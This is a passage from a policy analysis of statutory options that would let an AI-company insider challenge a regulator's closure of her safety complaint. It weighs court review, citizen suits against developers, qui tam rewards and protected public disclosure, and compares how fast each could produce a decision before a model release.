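A statute that lets a judge review a regulator's dismissal of a complaint has to address the rulings that weakened campaign-finance complainants' right to sue. Two instructions in the statute would solve most of that problem.

> Within 30 days of a closure or review, the person who made the report may petition the superior court. The court shall decide questions of law for itself, even if the office also relied on its discretion. It may set aside the office's choice of priorities only if that choice was arbitrary or improper.

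The second sentence would stop an office from shielding a legal error from review by also citing its workload. The third would still let the office dismiss a complaint because of its workload. European data-protection law makes roughly the same distinction.

The statute should also forbid retaliation against anyone who uses the right. S. 1792 leaves it unclear whether suing a regulator is protected, although Ganz and Koch write that whistleblower laws usually protect people who exercise rights of appeal and complaint.

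Each petition would take government lawyers away from other cases. The developer would probably join the lawsuit to defend its reading of the framework, and would face months of uncertainty about a closed complaint. A rival or a campaign group might also support an insider's petition to see the company's documents. Judges can prevent that by reviewing only the office's file, keeping sensitive material under seal, and refusing to order new evidence from the developer.

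Past cases suggest that a ruling would come too late. CREW waited four years for its first judgment, and the European watch repairers waited two. A ruling in the evaluator's case might still settle what "where appropriate" means in a safety framework, which would affect later releases by every company that uses the phrase. Court review is therefore better for correcting a regulator's misreading of the law than for stopping the imminent release of a dangerous model.

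*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a scheme in which frontier developers would need official approval, and recommends protections and rewards for their staff. Under such a scheme, an insider could challenge a decision to approve a model, and the federal presumption against reviewing refusals to enforce would not apply, though she would still need standing. The scheme would cost far more than a right to contest the closure of a complaint, and *Certified Safe* recommends that governments and companies study how to reduce the regulatory burden.

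### A lawsuit against the developer

Lawmakers could instead let the insider enforce the framework herself, as citizens can enforce pollution permits.

> A person who gives written notice to the Attorney General and the developer may ask the superior court to order the developer to follow its framework if the Attorney General has not sued within 60 days of the notice. The court shall dismiss the case if the developer has complied.

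The notice may help the evaluator more than the lawsuit would. A company that had skipped a test could end the dispute by running it within 60 days, which would give her what she wanted halfway to the release. If the company refused, she could sue on day 61 and ask for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order issued before trial. Judges often decide such requests within weeks. She would have to persuade the judge that she was likely to win and that waiting would cause serious harm, and her case would rest on a framework that the company had worded to its own advantage. An injunction before day 120 is possible but unlikely, and a final judgment could not come that soon.

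Giving insiders the right to sue would be expensive for developers. They would have to defend their testing decisions in court against people who know their weaknesses, and one injunction could delay a product worth billions of dollars. The regulator would also face a risk, because a badly prepared case could lead a court to interpret the law narrowly, which would limit the state's own enforcement.

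An employee in a severance dispute could threaten to seek an injunction to get a better deal. The clause reduces this incentive by offering no damages. Lawmakers could also require a judge to approve any settlement, let the Attorney General join the case at any time, and make anyone who sues in bad faith pay the developer's legal costs. Some developers would probably respond to the new right by writing vaguer frameworks, which is a good reason to set minimum tests by law before creating it.

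Congress is not considering anything as broad. According to the legislation tracker PolicyRisk, the FRONTIER Act would give the licensed organisations that assess developers wide immunity from lawsuits, but allow a narrow federal claim for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. That claim would not help someone trying to prevent the injury.

### A share of the penalty

A qui tam clause would add money to the right to sue.

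> A person may sue under seal, in the state's name, for the civil penalties in this act. The Attorney General has 60 days to take over the case. The person shall receive 15 to 30 percent of what the state recovers, and less if she delayed her report to increase the penalty.

Under SB 53's penalty cap, the evaluator could receive at most $300,000 for one violation. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year. An insider paid that much would be risking her career for less than seven months' pay, and the sum might also be too small to interest a lawyer.

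Larger penalties create the opposite problem, because they could reward insiders for delaying a report. The FRONTIER Act would allow penalties of up to $1 million a day, so an insider with a 30 percent share could gain up to $300,000 for each day she kept quiet. The last words of the clause address this, much as the SEC can reduce awards to people who delay unreasonably.

Opponents of rewards also fear false reports. Beri and Baker reply that the number of false reports matters less than how many succeed, which again depends on a regulator with enough skilled staff. They favour paying AI whistleblowers more than the SEC's 10 to 30 percent, unless penalties are large enough for that share to be a sufficient incentive. But the reward must stay below the penalty, or an employee and her company could agree to break the law and share the difference between the two. They also suggest that auditors,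 who already have reasons to find violations, might not qualify on the same terms.

The nearest proposals for AI are bills, described in Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus*, that would reward people who report illegal exports of AI chips and other technology. They follow the SEC's model and would let foreign citizens claim rewards. Like the SEC's programme, they would not help an insider whose report the agency closes. A qui tam clause would let that insider sue on the state's behalf, though the state could still end the lawsuit if it had the power to dismiss it, as the federal government does.

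A qui tam case would almost certainly not produce a decision before the release, when the complaint might still be under seal.

### Going to legislators or the public

The last option protects the insider's job if she tells someone else that the regulator and the company have both failed, but it gives her no power over either.

> No employer may punish a person for giving information about a report to a legislator or legislative committee. No employer may punish a person for telling the public about a danger or violation if she reasonably believes that it is imminent and serious, or that officials have not acted adequately on her report. This section does not protect the release of classified information or of details that would help someone cause the harm.

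Gitau and colleagues would protect an insider's public disclosure if she has reported internally or to officials and "no adequate action has been taken within a reasonable period". They would also protect it if she reasonably believes that the danger is imminent and serious, or that reporting would be futile or lead to retaliation or the hiding of evidence. They would not protect the disclosure of classified information.

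Two changes would improve it. The first condition doesn't say who judges whether the regulator's action was adequate, so an insider could lose her protection if a court later found that it was. A test based on her reasonable belief avoids that. The futility condition is too generous, since many insiders could reasonably expect any agency to be slow, and a company's lawyers would argue that it let them skip the regulator altogether. The clause above omits that condition.

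In the PDF of their guide, Ganz and Koch call protection for public disclosure unprecedented in the United States and do not recommend it. In the web version, they say an excellent bill would protect it, at least when the danger is imminent and material. Such protection does have a precedent for government workers. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled for an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to remove marshals from overnight flights. The federal law that protected him covers disclosures to anyone, unless a statute specifically forbids them or the information is classified. If Congress protected public disclosure by AI developers' insiders, it would be extending an existing rule to private employees.

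Publicity has worked once against a frontier developer, when OpenAI backed down over its exit agreements. Five senators later wrote to its chief executive, Sam Altman, and AIWI credits the affair with influencing SB 53 and S. 1792. The SEC, which received the employees' complaint about the agreements, has not publicly disclosed any action. But the public could easily see what was wrong with a contract that took back an employee's shares for criticising the company. A missing evaluation is harder to explain to them, and the company can reply that another test covered the same ground.

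If insiders could publish their complaints, a regulator would lose some control over its priorities, because a news story can push a weak complaint ahead of a strong one. Developers fear for their secrets and reputations, and a mistaken accusation can do lasting damage. The statute could require an insider to give the regulator a few days' notice of what she intends to publish, so that officials could ask her to remove dangerous material. They should not be able to forbid publication, because the regulator could then suppress criticism of itself.

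Gitau and colleagues present public disclosure as an alternative to heavier regulation, since companies could innovate freely while insiders raised the alarm if risks arose. This is only partly convincing, because publicity puts pressure on a company but somebody still needs the power to stop it. Ganz and Koch write that an agency able to act is as important as protection for whistleblowers.

### Would a decision come before the release?

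The table counts days from the closing letter and assumes the release happens on day 120. The estimates are based on how similar rights have worked in other fields.

| Right | When the evaluator could expect a result | Before the release? |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | Day 0, with the closing letter | Yes, but the decision would be the same |
| Review by a different official | Day 45 by the clause; about day 100 with delays like OSHA's in 2025 | Probably |
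| Review with a technical panel | Day 75 by the clause | Probably, if specialists were already under contract |
| Lawsuit over a late decision | Does not apply, because the office decided in eight weeks | No |
| Court review of the closure | Two to four years | No |
| Lawsuit against the developer | Day 60 if the company runs the tests; a preliminary ruling by about day 120 at best | Possibly |
| Qui tam action | Several years | No |
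| Legislators or the public | Within days | Yes, but publicity is not a decision |

Even a timely decision in her favour might not stop the model's release. SB 53 provides for civil penalties but does not explicitly authorise the Attorney General to block a release. The state's lawsuit against OpenAI also seeks an injunction, so the Attorney General's office evidently believes it can ask for one. But it would have to persuade a judge before day 120, and a review that succeeded on day 100 would leave the office less than three weeks to do so.

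### Which law could contain these rights?

California could add all seven clauses to SB 53, and its courts could hear a case from an insider who had suffered no injury. The FRONTIER Act is the obvious place for a federal version, since it would create an official to receive reports. Congress could change "may review" to "shall review" for insiders' reports, set a deadline, and require written reasons. Gitau and colleagues propose amending S. 1792 to protect reports about breaches of state AI laws, including reports to state attorneys general. Their amendment would protect the evaluator when she wrote to the California office a second time.

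Congress can require an agency to answer an insider and to review its own decision, but it can't give her standing in federal court just by saying that she may sue. The clauses on late decisions, court review and lawsuits against the developer would therefore be much weaker in a federal act than in a state one. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, has said the proposal would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If Congress displaced the state-law duty to follow a safety framework, an insider could keep a state right to contest a closure but have no violation left to report.

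The bill's sponsors see uniformity as a benefit. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters praised the bill for replacing a patchwork of state rules with clear, uniform standards. A developer that sells the same model everywhere has good reason to want one set of rules. Congress could set one federal standard and still let state courts hear insiders' cases under it.

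Beri and Baker think that introducing a very generous whistleblower programme all at once could give companies a reason to resist other measures such as audits, and that a gradual expansion may work better. Written reasons for a dismissal and a review by another official would be a sensible first step, since they place little burden on developers and need no court. Published figures would then show lawmakers how often reviewers changed a decision. If reviewers hardly ever did so, insiders would have better evidence for requesting a right to sue.
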